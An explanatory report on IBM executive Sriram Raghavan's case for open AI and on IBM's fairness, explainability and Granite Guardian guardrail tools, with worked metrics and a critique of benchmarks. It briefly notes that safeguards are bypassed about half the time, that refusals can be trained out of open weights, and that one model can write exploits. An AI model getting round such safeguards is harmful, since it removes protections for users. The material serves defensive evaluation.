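# Sriram Raghavan, Granite Guardian and IBM's Open Tools for Trustworthy AI

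## Sriram Raghavan's case for open AI and open safety tools

Sriram Raghavan is a computer scientist and IBM executive who led the company's AI research from about 2019 to 2026. He argues that AI becomes safer and more trustworthy when companies develop models, tests and safety tools in the open, where outsiders can examine and change them. IBM has released a good deal of free software in that spirit, and three of the releases bear directly on safety and trust:

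- AI Fairness 360 (2018), a toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in machine-learning models
- AI Explainability 360 (2019), a toolkit for explaining why a model gave a particular result
- Granite Guardian (from October 2024), a family of models that flag risky text going into or out of other AI systems

IBM's research teams built these tools, and the first came out before Raghavan took charge. He joined the company after a doctorate at Stanford and later directed its research lab in India. He became vice president of IBM Research AI around March 2019, a promotion Mohapatra reported in *This techie holds the key to IBM's huge bet*. He led more than 750 scientists and engineers there, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Sriram Raghavan*, and still held the post in April 2026. By May 7, an IBM announcement (2026) listed him as general manager of IBM Software in India and of the Software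 Innovation Lab. His new job includes speeding up "the commercialization of research innovations", according to IBM's *Sriram Raghavan*. He made most of his statements on openness while he was vice president.

### Some terms

"Open" can mean several things. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that also requires the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the system. With open weights alone, outsiders can test what a model does but have to guess what data it was trained on.

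A guardrail model checks the text going into or out of another AI system for a given risk. One such risk is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Another is an ungrounded answer in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method many businesses use in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. An answer is grounded if those documents support it, so a grounded answer can still be false if the documents are wrong.

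Any detector will miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. Suppose a company receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and its guardrail model flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, 125 in total. Recall, the share of harmful items that the detector catches, is 80%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), is 0.71, which some leaderboards would show as 71.

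If harm is rarer, with 100 harmful prompts among 10,000, the same detector still catches 80 of them at the same recall and false positive rate. But it also flags 495 harmless prompts, so its precision drops to 14%. Precision and F1 scores therefore mean little unless the reader knows how much of the test material was harmful.

### What Raghavan has said

On December 5, 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of about 50 companies, universities and research bodies that favour open development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had taken a closed approach, were not members. Raghavan told Fortune that the members believed in open technology and also in "open ways of even defining safety, open ways of benchmarking" (Lazzaro, *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, 2023). This goes further than arguing that code should be free. A company that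 builds a model usually also decides what counts as harm and which test scores to publish, and Raghavan wanted the field to settle those matters in public.

He declined to say what "open" meant. He said there were "different levels of gradation", and that the Alliance would form a working group to define them and to ask what developers should always have to disclose. Lazzaro was wary of this, and had some reason to be. That summer, researchers had called Meta's description of its Llama 2 model as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and a company that fails a strict definition could benefit from a sliding scale. But a scale is still more accurate, because a developer can release weights, code and data separately.

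The founders of the AI Alliance had motives besides safety. ETCentric's *IBM and Meta Debut AI Alliance for Safe Artificial Intelligence* reports that Raghavan told VentureBeat they were responding to a shift towards closed development and to debates about AI risk that might stifle innovation. The Alliance also promised a catalogue of vetted safety tools, and a spokesperson pointed reporters to open toolkits for explainability, privacy, robustness and fairness, according to Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023). At launch, the Alliance had no governing board or technical oversight committee.

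When IBM released its Granite 3.0 language models in October 2024, Raghavan spent most of an interview on cost and efficiency. He described the new Granite Guardian models as a "cloak of protection" around the main model, against toxic or biased output and jailbreak attempts by users. SiliconANGLE's *Boosting business ROI* (2024) is based on the interview, which took place at an IBM event where the outlet's video arm was a paid media partner.

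In 2025 he made this case to open-source developers. He recorded an episode of the podcast AI Confidential, "Building transparent, open-source AI", at the AllThingsOpen.ai conference; MyPodcastData dates the episode to April 22. The best account of his keynote is All Things Open's *Why small models are making a big impact in AI accessibility*. He argued in the keynote that progress depends on core technologies that a global community shapes and tests. He pointed to three projects that IBM had given to the Linux Foundation: Data Prep Kit, which cleans training data, Docling, which turns documents into machine-readable text, and BeeAI, a framework for building AI agents (systems that act as well as answer). None of the three is a safety tool, and their link to trust was transparency about data. IBM publishes documentation of what went into its models, including a "software bill of materials",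 and other developers can follow the same cleaning recipes.

Raghavan's fullest remarks on safety tools come from a talk at the University of Notre Dame on October 8, 2025, recorded and transcribed in ThinkND's *Generative Computing*. He described AI governance as a set of rings, each adding new risks to the earlier ones. Older machine learning raised concerns about fairness, robustness and explainability. Language models added made-up answers and the problem of provenance, because a business now gets its model from somebody else and "God knows what they trained it on". Agents added the danger of wrong or unauthorised actions, but a company whose agent calls the right tools still has to worry about fairness.

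He then went through IBM's releases for these problems: the Risk Atlas, a public catalogue of risks; a fact-checking pipeline; a collection of methods for tracing an answer to its source text; and Granite Guardian. The Granite Guardian models came in three sizes under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. He asked the audience to "break our software". He did not name AI Fairness 360 or AI Explainability 360, although fairness and explainability make up much of his innermost ring.

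The same talk shows how limited his call for openness is. Raghavan expects agents to combine one large model, which plans, with many small ones that each do a narrow task well and cheaply. IBM builds and publishes the small models. For the large ones, it had just announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models are closed.

### The argument in four steps

The argument in these remarks starts with the idea that the more people can examine a system, the more faults they find. Red Hat, the open-source software company owned by IBM, likewise argues that a permissive licence lets more people experiment with a model and so report and fix its safety problems. The comparison with ordinary software holds only partly, because a programmer can spot a bad line by reading source code, whereas people find most faults in a model by running it, which they can also do with many closed models. Open weights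 clearly help with repair. Raghavan noted at Notre Dame that some ways of steering a model require changes to its internals, which a user can make only with access to the weights.

The next argument is for shared tests. If two vendors each report 95% on their own tests, a buyer can't tell which is better. A public test with public scoring lets the buyer compare them. This is the soundest part of the case, but it requires only the test to be open, since anyone with paid access can run a public benchmark on a closed model.

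The third step is free tools, which spread good practice to companies that would never commission such tools themselves. Raghavan recognizes that price is not the only obstacle. He told the Notre Dame audience that the average software engineer has never learned how to evaluate an AI system. He also recalled that excellent doctoral work on probabilistic databases, a field near his own, never reached industry because understanding the numbers took an advanced degree in statistics. A fairness toolkit could easily fail to reach industry for the same reason.

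The last step in the argument is that businesses trust what they can check. Few customers will ever audit a model or read its data documentation. They rely on researchers and auditors who do, so this step holds only to the extent that someone competent has examined the model and its documentation.

### Extending the case to dangerous models

Raghavan's examples are mostly small models for office work. His colleague Rob Thomas, who heads IBM's software business and is its chief commercial officer, went much further in April 2026. Anthropic had just previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at a level few human experts match. It had restricted access so that defenders would get the model first. In *Open Source, After Mythos*, Thomas (2026) called such restriction "an understandable instinct" but argued against making it the rule. He wrote that no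 single company can foresee every failure or hostile use, and that once a technology becomes infrastructure, "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". He did not ask Anthropic to publish the weights of Mythos, but he applied the logic of open-source software to "the models themselves" and argued that the case for openness grows stronger as the technology becomes more critical.

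Scrutiny can fix defects, but a model like Mythos is working as intended when it hacks. It would still write exploits for whoever held a copy, however many researchers had inspected it. Thomas has a better point about defenders, because a gated programme reaches only the ones its owner picks, while the rest wait. Whether wide release would help them on balance depends on whether they can patch faster than attackers can attack, and the essay offers no evidence on that. When Business Standard asked Raghavan in November about security worries over new frontier models, he too talked about speed (*AI will create more software, transform developers' roles*, 2026). He said companies must build AI into their defences, since those that wait for a person to approve every fix will fall behind. He also wanted stricter controls on agents' identities, permissions and access to internal systems.

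### Does an open safety tool support an open model?

Granite Guardian is good evidence for making safety tools open, but almost none for making models open. It judges text, so a company can use it to check what goes into and comes out of any language model, including a closed one rented over the internet. Raghavan promoted this as an advantage at Notre Dame, saying "there is no requirement on what the actual LLM can be". The reasons for publishing Guardian are therefore the same whether the model it guards is open or closed, so someone could consistently support publishing all guardrails while wanting frontier models to stay closed.

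A guardrail on an open model works only if whoever deploys the model chooses to run it. A bank with a chatbot on its website wants one to protect it from harmful prompts and answers, but a fraudster who downloads an open-weight model can simply leave the guardrail off. The provider of a closed model runs the filter on its own servers, where users can try to fool it but cannot remove it. Training an open model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals out and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. IBM has seen a mild form of this problem. Raghavan said that people had compressed earlier Granite releases and done "interesting things" with them, until "the model isn't what we released at all". IBM now signs its models cryptographically, which lets users confirm that a copy is genuine but does not stop anyone from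 altering one.

Critics of open release press this point. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chaired the 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). According to a summary by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the experts found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limits, and that misuse was harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Tracing matters as much as prevention because a provider can look through its logs and cut off an abuser, but no one keeps such logs when a stranger runs a model on a private machine.

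The same group's findings also lend some support to the other side. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, which suggests that keeping a capability closed delays its spread by months. It also cited tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time, so even a filter that users cannot remove can be bypassed.

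IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* concedes that releasing any model, including an open-source one, is risky. To reduce the risk, IBM vets each piece of training data, works with outside partners who attack the models to find weaknesses, and publishes guardrail models alongside them. The first two measures protect better against misuse, because a user can switch off a guardrail model, whereas dangerous material left out of the training data stays out unless a determined user adds it back. Raghavan's own remarks support a stronger reply. If openness comes in degrees, the right degree can depend on what a model is able to do, and a model that summarises contracts on a laptop gives a criminal little that he could not get elsewhere. This argument defends Granite well but not Thomas's essay, in which the case for openness gets stronger as the stakes rise.

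IBM also has a financial interest in the answer. Thomas wrote that open systems push competition "up the stack", towards implementation, reliability and trust, which is where IBM sells. *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’* (Millward, 2026) reports that IBM's AI business passed $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and the question in its title is chief executive Arvind Krishna's pitch to customers. Free, interchangeable models benefit such a company, much as scarce ones benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, so the motive is little help in judging who is right. It does help explain why IBM gives away the Granite Guardian models but sells watsonx.governance, the governance product it builds around tools like them, and "regulatory packs" that list the evidence a company must gather to comply with a particular law.

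## AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360

IBM's two older toolkits are for prediction models, such as the ones banks use to score loan applications, rather than for language models. Both are software libraries under the same Apache 2.0 licence as Granite Guardian. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), written by eighteen IBM researchers in Yorktown Heights, New Delhi and Bangalore, described the fairness toolkit. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the explanation toolkit. Ten people worked on both papers, but Raghavan was not an author of either.

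The fairness team wanted to bring methods from academic papers into industry. Open fairness libraries already existed, but many could only detect bias, and one, Aequitas, had a licence that prohibited commercial use. AI Fairness 360 launched with 71 measures and nine algorithms for reducing bias, which the team took from eight published papers and put into a common format. Within days, a fairness researcher asked to add his own group's algorithm.

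### Measuring bias

To use the toolkit, a company first has to decide which outcome is favourable (getting the loan, say), which attribute it wants to protect, such as sex or race, and which group has historically had the advantage. The toolkit's term for that group is "privileged", and the other group is "unprivileged". Two simple measures compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome:

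- Statistical parity difference = P(favourable | unprivileged) − P(favourable | privileged)
- Disparate impact = P(favourable | unprivileged) ÷ P(favourable | privileged)

If both groups receive favorable outcomes at the same rate, the statistical parity difference is 0 and the disparate impact is 1. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply to a bank for loans, and it approves 36 of the men and 12 of the women. The approval rates are 60% and 30%, so the statistical parity difference is −0.3 and the disparate impact is 0.5. A bank that approves 6% of men and 3% of women also has a disparate impact of 0.5, but its statistical parity difference is only −0.03.

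Neither measure accounts for who would have repaid. Equal opportunity difference does, by comparing approval rates only among people who turn out to be good borrowers. A bank can do well on one measure and badly on another, and researchers have shown that no model can meet every definition of fairness at once. Bellamy and colleagues gave the example of a public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They thought the two sides were arguing about which measure was right. They concluded that no measure is best in every setting, so the toolkit offers many and users have to choose using knowledge of their own field, which proved difficult.

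### Reducing bias

A company can reduce bias by changing the training data (pre-processing), the way the model learns (in-processing) or the model's outputs (post-processing). The choice depends partly on what the company has access to. For example, a bank that rents a scoring model from a vendor can't retrain it, so it can only adjust the outputs.

Adversarial debiasing trains the loan model alongside a second model that predicts each applicant's sex from the loan model's predictions. The loan model learns to predict accurately while making the applicant's sex as hard as possible for the second model to predict. Reject option classification instead changes the loan model's outputs, and only in borderline cases, where the model is least certain. In those cases, it approves applicants from the unprivileged group and refuses those from the privileged group.

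Reweighing, which works on the data, is the easiest method to follow by hand. It keeps every record as it is but makes some count for more in training. Each record gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group, outcome)

The product on top is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the figure below is how common it really is. In the bank's records, 60% of applicants are men and 48% of all applicants got a loan, so approved men would make up 28.8% of the records if sex made no difference. They actually make up 36%, so each approved man gets a weight of 0.288 ÷ 0.36 = 0.8. The same sum gives the other weights:

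| Group and outcome | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, approved | 36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Men, refused | 24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Women, approved | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Women, refused | 28 | about 0.74 | 20.8 |

Weighted approvals now come to 28.8 out of 60 for men and 19.2 out of 40 for women. Both rates are 48%, and the disparate impact is 1.

Bellamy and colleagues also applied reweighing to US census data, with a high income as the favourable outcome. It cut the statistical parity difference between women and men in the test records from about −0.20 to −0.01. But these figures, like the 48% above, describe the weighted data. A model trained on that data can still treat the groups differently by picking up on job history or another feature correlated with sex. The weights also can't show whether the original gap came from prejudice or from real differences in people's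 ability to repay.

The team therefore also tested the predictions of trained models, using the census data, German credit records and records on reoffending. They split each dataset at random 25 times to see how much the results varied. On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing made the predictions much fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also made them fairer, but accuracy fell significantly. Two other post-processing methods, designed to equalise error rates between groups, changed little. The results were much less certain for the German data, which has only 1,000 records, so a small lender should be careful about relying on a single run.

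### Explaining a decision

A bank that has evened out its approval rates still has to tell a particular applicant why it turned her down. Arya and colleagues started from the observation that people want different things from an explanation, so no single method will do. They sorted the methods with a short series of questions:

- Does the user want to understand the data or the model?
- If it is the model, does the user care about one decision (a local explanation) or the model's behaviour as a whole (a global one)?
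- Is the model simple enough to read directly, or does it need a separate method to explain it after training (a post-hoc explanation)?

A short list of if-then rules can be understood directly, unlike a large neural network. Users of the chart also choose between a fixed explanation and one that responds to follow-up questions. The toolkit did not support follow-up questions, and the team marked that gap on the chart and invited others to fill it.

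The toolkit's web demonstration uses data on real credit applications from FICO, the US credit-scoring company, and gives three people three different explanations.

The developer wants to know how the model works overall. She can use a generalized linear rule model, which is made up of readable rules such as "few late payments and a long credit history", each with a weight that raises or lowers the score. Arya and colleagues admitted that a model with tens of rules takes real effort to interpret, so they added graphs that show the effect of each feature on its own.

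The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. A method called ProtoDash finds a few past applicants who resemble the current one and weights each by how well they represent the case. The toolkit also scores the match on each feature as exp(−|difference| ÷ standard deviation), which is 1 when two applicants have the same value and about 0.37 when they are one standard deviation apart. If the similar applicants repaid their loans, the officer has a reason to approve the current applicant. But the officer can't tell from the comparison which features the model relied on.

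For an applicant who wants to know what she could change, the contrastive explanations method looks for the smallest changes that would flip the decision, such as a longer record of on-time payments. It also finds the smallest part of her application that would be enough to produce the same decision. The method generally needs access to the model's internals, so a bank could hardly use it on a vendor's closed model. This is one of the few places where either toolkit directly supports Raghavan's case for open models.

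AI Explainability 360 also has two automatic checks on whether an explanation is correct. Faithfulness replaces features one at a time with a neutral value and records the model's confidence in its decision. If the explanation is correct, confidence should drop most when the highest-ranked features are replaced. Monotonicity starts from neutral values and restores the features that favour the decision one at a time, from least to most important, to see whether confidence keeps rising. An explanation could pass both checks and still make no sense to the applicant. Arya and colleagues described the checks as stand-ins for human evaluation, which they considered the gold standard.

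### How practitioners use the fairness toolkits

In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee (2021) presented a study with Jatinder Singh on whether such toolkits suit commercial work. They compared six open toolkits and consulted practitioners through a focus group, interviews and a survey. According to Thirunahari's class summary, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, they found compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, and inadequate documentation and support. A company is unlikely to keep using a library that doesn't work with the rest of its software, even if the mathematics is sound.

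RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, compared toolkits and rated AI Fairness 360 the most comprehensive open-source one. But it found no toolkit that both taught beginners and could reduce bias. The ones that could reduce bias required some prior expertise in fairness.

For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues asked 11 industry practitioners to think aloud as they used AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that began at Microsoft, then surveyed 56 practitioners to see how widely the findings held. Some participants dropped sensitive features such as race from the data, but other features can stand in for race, and without a record of it nobody can measure disparities between racial groups. Others copied the example code or changed the problem to fit the toolkit. Most of AI Fairness 360's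 measures expect a yes-or-no outcome, for instance, so a bank that decides how much to lend might study only whether it lends.

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues asked whether toolkits change how people think about harm. They interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom 11 had already used Fairlearn, 9 had used AI Fairness 360, and 10 had no practical experience with fairness. Everyone talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The 10 newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and did a similar task about demand for medical services.

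Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily consider fairness. Afterwards, they discussed unfair outputs and trade-offs between measures or with accuracy. But 6 of the 10 ran every available measure without considering what it meant, and declared the model satisfactory once certain values, often arbitrary ones, looked right. So did 4 of the 9 participants with more experience and 2 of the 11 with the most. One participant said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". The choice of toolkit hardly mattered, and Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits made people more or less likely to consider wider harms, such as whether a hospital should use the model at all.

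The study doesn't show that toolkits cause box-ticking, because it had no comparison group of newcomers who did both tasks without the tutorial. The interviewers' questions also prompted some of the reflection, and one participant credited the discussion more than the toolkit. Without a toolkit, most newcomers would probably have skipped the check rather than done a more careful one. Contact with other people seemed to help. All ten participants who had dealt more with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose measures to suit the case, while half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every measure without thinking about what it meant. This fits Raghavan's remark that the average engineer has never learned to evaluate an AI system. Free tools probably spread good practice only when they come with some teaching.

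Balayn and colleagues also noted that post-processing can amount to direct discrimination when it sets different thresholds for different groups. One participant worried about how the public would react if a company admitted to changing its model's outputs this way. The same concern applies to a bank that uses reject option classification, because the applicant's group decides the outcome in borderline cases.

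IBM's researchers had anticipated some of these problems. Early versions of their web demonstration asked users to pick a dataset, the attributes to protect and the measures. This overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, so the team reduced the choices. Bellamy and colleagues also wrote that their measures and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations" and called for more work on guidance. The toolkit began with nine algorithms for reducing bias and, according to IBM's Tejada (2020) in *The AI Fairness 360 toolkit is becoming even more accessible*, had 11 by June 2020, though the additions are not much help to users who already had trouble choosing. It now also has a version for R, a language popular with statisticians, which opens it to more programmers.

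### Evidence on the explanation toolkit

AI Explainability 360 has had less outside scrutiny, and the main account of its use comes from IBM. In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) looked back on the toolkit's first two years. By then it had ten methods, including LIME and SHAP, two popular methods developed outside IBM that estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's decision. The team expected to add four more by the end of 2021.

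The closest thing to an independent test in their account is a 2018 contest that FICO ran on its credit data. IBM's entry used one of the toolkit's methods to build a model with two rules of three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict, with 70% of the score for accuracy and 30% for speed. IBM's entry came first. This is better evidence than an automatic check, because people who can predict a model's output have understood something about it. But the contest tested only one method, and only on data scientists, and FICO did not disclose the scores.

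No outside party judged the other cases in the 2021 paper. A chip maker used the toolkit to find which settings affected quality, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. At a large corporation, experts reviewed explanations of why a model had put customer complaints in the wrong category. They considered about 80% of the contrastive method's explanations reasonable, against 40% for an earlier method, and felt that this helped people trust the system. The result is ambiguous because a reasonable-sounding explanation of a mistake can also make people too forgiving of it. The case studies don't settle whether the explanation toolkit encourages the kind of box-ticking that Balayn and colleagues saw.

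### Maintenance

IBM moved AI Fairness 360 to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's AI organisation, in July 2020, and the foundation accepted AI Explainability 360 that September. The transfer lets outsiders take over the work but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. LF AI lists AI Fairness 360 as an incubation project, a stage below its established ones. AI Explainability 360 had been downloaded 26,218 times by September 2021, and fewer than three people a day were copying its code from GitHub. IBM had also built a commercial library on the toolkit, with extra proprietary methods.

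*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 fairness tools on GitHub and found that their developers maintain some much better than others, which may affect whether people use them. In 2026, the evidence on how well IBM's two toolkits are maintained is indirect and not very encouraging. Sattigeri, an IBM researcher who worked on both, says his current projects focus on the safety and governance of large language models, and Raghavan mentioned neither toolkit at Notre Dame. A company that wants to rely on either should check the date of the last release and whether anyone still answers bug reports.

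## How Granite Guardian detects risky text

IBM's two older toolkits cannot read free text, so IBM trained language models to find faults in what chatbots write. It released the first Granite Guardian models on October 21, 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*. One had 2 billion parameters (2B) and the other had 8 billion (8B). That December, in *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) explained how the models work. Raghavan was not an author, though the team thanked him for his support.

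### What goes in

Each check covers one risk, so a company that wants to check for two risks has to run the model twice. The software fills in a template that starts with an instruction to act as a safety agent and examine either the user's message or the assistant's. The text comes next, then a definition of the risk. The template ends by asking whether the message is harmful under that definition, and the model must answer "Yes" or "No".

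The 2024 models came with ten definitions:

| Risk | Where it can occur | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (general) | Prompts and responses | Anything widely considered harmful, including the next five risks |
| Social bias | Prompts and responses | Prejudice against a group with a shared identity |
| Profanity | Prompts and responses | Swearing and crude language, but not slurs against groups |
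| Sexual content | Prompts and responses | Explicit sexual material |
| Unethical behaviour | Prompts and responses | Fraud, theft, abuse of power and the like |
| Violence | Prompts and responses | Promoting or describing physical harm, including self-harm |
| Jailbreaking | Prompts | Attempts to get round a model's safety rules |
| Context relevance | Documents fetched for a question | Documents that don't help to answer it |
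| Groundedness | Responses | Claims that the documents contradict or don't support |
| Answer relevance | Responses | Answers that don't address the question |

A company that runs only the profanity check may let racial slurs through, because the definition of profanity leaves them out. Users can put their own definition in the same slot.

IBM drew on its AI Risk Atlas, the catalogue Raghavan mentioned at Notre Dame, when developing the models. The company also uses the Atlas to guide its wider work on safety and governance.

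The last three risks in the table concern RAG, and each check uses a different pair of texts. For groundedness, the model gets the documents and the answer but not the question. Padhi and colleagues gave the example of a passage about *Eat*, an Andy Warhol film that Jonas Mekas first showed on July 16, 1964. The passage also gives Mekas's date of birth, December 24, 1922. If a chatbot says the film was first shown on that date, its answer is ungrounded even though the date appears in the passage. For answer relevance, the model gets the question and the answer but not the documents. If a user asks in what month the Australian Football League season originally began, an answer that gives the month it begins now fails this check, even if the documents support it.

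### From an answer to a score

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Granite Guardian's first token should be "Yes" or "No", but the probability may be spread over variants such as "yes" with a small letter. The scoring method therefore looks at the 20 likeliest first tokens and adds up the probabilities of the "Yes" variants and, separately, those of the "No" variants. The probability of risk is then

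risk = sum for "Yes" ÷ (sum for "Yes" + sum for "No")

Suppose the "Yes" variants add up to 0.60 and the "No" variants to 0.25. The calculation leaves out the other 0.15, which belongs to unrelated tokens, so the risk is 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.71. A company that sets its threshold at 0.5 would flag this text, and one that sets it at 0.8 would let it through.

The model also gives a plain label, the first token it generates, which doesn't always match the risk score. If "No" has a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.30 and "yes" 0.20, the label is "No" but the risk is 0.56. The score shows how strongly the model leans towards "Yes", so a risk of 0.71 doesn't necessarily mean that 71% of such texts are harmful. A company therefore has to find a suitable threshold by trying the model on its own data.

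### Training

The team took Granite 3.0 models that IBM had already trained to follow instructions and trained them further on labeled examples. These models worked better than the versions without instruction training, perhaps because instruction training usually includes some safety training.

Many of the examples came from HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic about harmless behaviour in chatbots. The team had three language models respond to the opening prompts, then sent 7,000 prompt-response pairs to DataForce, a data-labelling company. Three people independently labelled the prompt and response in each pair as safe or unsafe and chose a type of harm. The conference version of the paper (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) described two ways of combining the labels. The strict rule counted an item as unsafe if at least two of the three people labelled it unsafe, and the relaxed rule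 required only one.

The annotators agreed least about jailbreaking, with agreement scores of 0.725 for prompts and 0.670 for responses, compared with more than 0.8 for every other type of harm. IBM describes the annotators as socioeconomically diverse. The 2024 paper lists 18 of them, all in the United States and eight in Florida, so the customers of a company elsewhere may disagree with them about what counts as harmful.

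For the second round, the team ran an early version of Granite Guardian on about 11,000 unlabelled examples and looked for those where "Yes" and "No" were almost equally likely, because the model learns most from people's labels on such examples. The early version had marked only 409 of the responses as unsafe. To keep some balance, the team chose 400 of these and 600 of those marked safe. Since the 400 were almost all of the unsafe responses, only the safe ones were really selected for being hard.

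The rest of the training data was synthetic. Language models wrote harmful prompts from a list of topics, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. Without the harmless examples, a detector can learn to react to single words. The team also included jailbreak examples, and DataForce's annotators labelled about 2,000 of the synthetic pairs.

For the RAG risks, the team took public sets of questions, documents and correct answers, and had a language model write faulty versions. One example used a document about Peggy Seeger, an American folk singer who had lived in Britain for more than 30 years, and a question about her nationality. The ungrounded answer was "British", and the irrelevant answer was that she had lived in Britain for decades, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

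### IBM's test results

Padhi and colleagues compared the models with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, two other families of guardrail models, on public test sets of harmful and harmless text. Their main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

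| Model | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 0.627 | 0.852 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.438 | 0.295 | 0.849 |

The larger Granite Guardian had the best AUC and F1. It caught more harmful items than Llama Guard but was less precise. The smaller model caught slightly more than the larger one, but nearly four in ten of the items it flagged were harmless.

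On groundedness, the 8B model had an average AUC of 0.854 across nine test sets, second to MiniCheck, a specialist model of similar size that scored 0.873. That is a good result for a model that covers many other risks, although WeCheck, another specialist, reached 0.850 with a twentieth of the parameters. The test sets use summaries, dialogues and paraphrases to check whether a model can tell if one text agrees with another, but a company's RAG system may fetch longer and messier documents.

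The team did not report scores for context relevance or answer relevance because the field had not agreed on standard tests. It reported that the model caught every jailbreak in a dataset called ToxicChat. It did not report a false positive rate, which matters because a detector that flagged everything would also catch every jailbreak.

### False alarms

About 41% of the items in the harm tests were harmful. A bank's chatbot will receive a far smaller share of harmful prompts, so precision, the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful, will be much lower. At a threshold where the 8B model wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items, it caught 68% of the harmful ones. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. At the same rates, the model would catch 68 harmful prompts but also flag 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 6% of the 1,058 flagged prompts would be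 harmful.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harm. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught 29% of harmful items, so the bank would catch 29 harmful prompts and get 99 false alarms. At 0.1%, it would catch about 7 and get about 10 false alarms. The default setting catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless test items, which would give the bank nearly 1,400 false alarms.

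Real traffic is probably easier to classify than the test set. Many of the harmless test items come from attempts to provoke a chatbot or deliberately resemble harmful requests, whereas most bank customers ask about cards and loans. How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the bank does with it. Logging 990 prompts for later review is tedious, but refusing to answer 990 customers could make the chatbot useless. IBM recommends the main models for monitoring and spot checks, where some delay and cost are acceptable. For uses that need a faster, cheaper model, it offers a much smaller one, with 38 million parameters, that recognises only hate, abuse and profanity.

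### Weaknesses in the tests

The comparison with ShieldGemma is unfair. ShieldGemma enforces a policy that the user chooses, and the team gave it only the one for "Dangerous Content". The test sets also contain sexual content, hate speech and other harms that this policy need not cover. That helps explain why ShieldGemma caught less than 30% of harmful items, although about 85% of the items it flagged were harmful. The comparison with Llama Guard is more useful to a buyer because Llama Guard ran with its full default list of risks. Granite Guardian's lead over Llama Guard depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 32% of harmful items, three percentage points more than Granite Guardian.

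A more serious problem is where the test prompts came from. Padhi and colleagues said they had favoured test sets unlike the training data. But three of the sets, Aegis, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, draw on HH-RLHF, as the training data does, and they supply nearly half of all the test items. The team did not report removing prompts that appear in both. The 8B model's F1 scores make this hard to dismiss:

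| Test set | Draws on HH-RLHF | Granite Guardian 8B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Yes | 0.874 | 0.743 |
| BeaverTails | Yes | 0.776 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF | Yes | 0.780 | 0.743 |
| ToxicChat | No | 0.649 | 0.596 |
| OpenAI moderation | No | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| XSTest, harmful responses | No | 0.849 | 0.908 |

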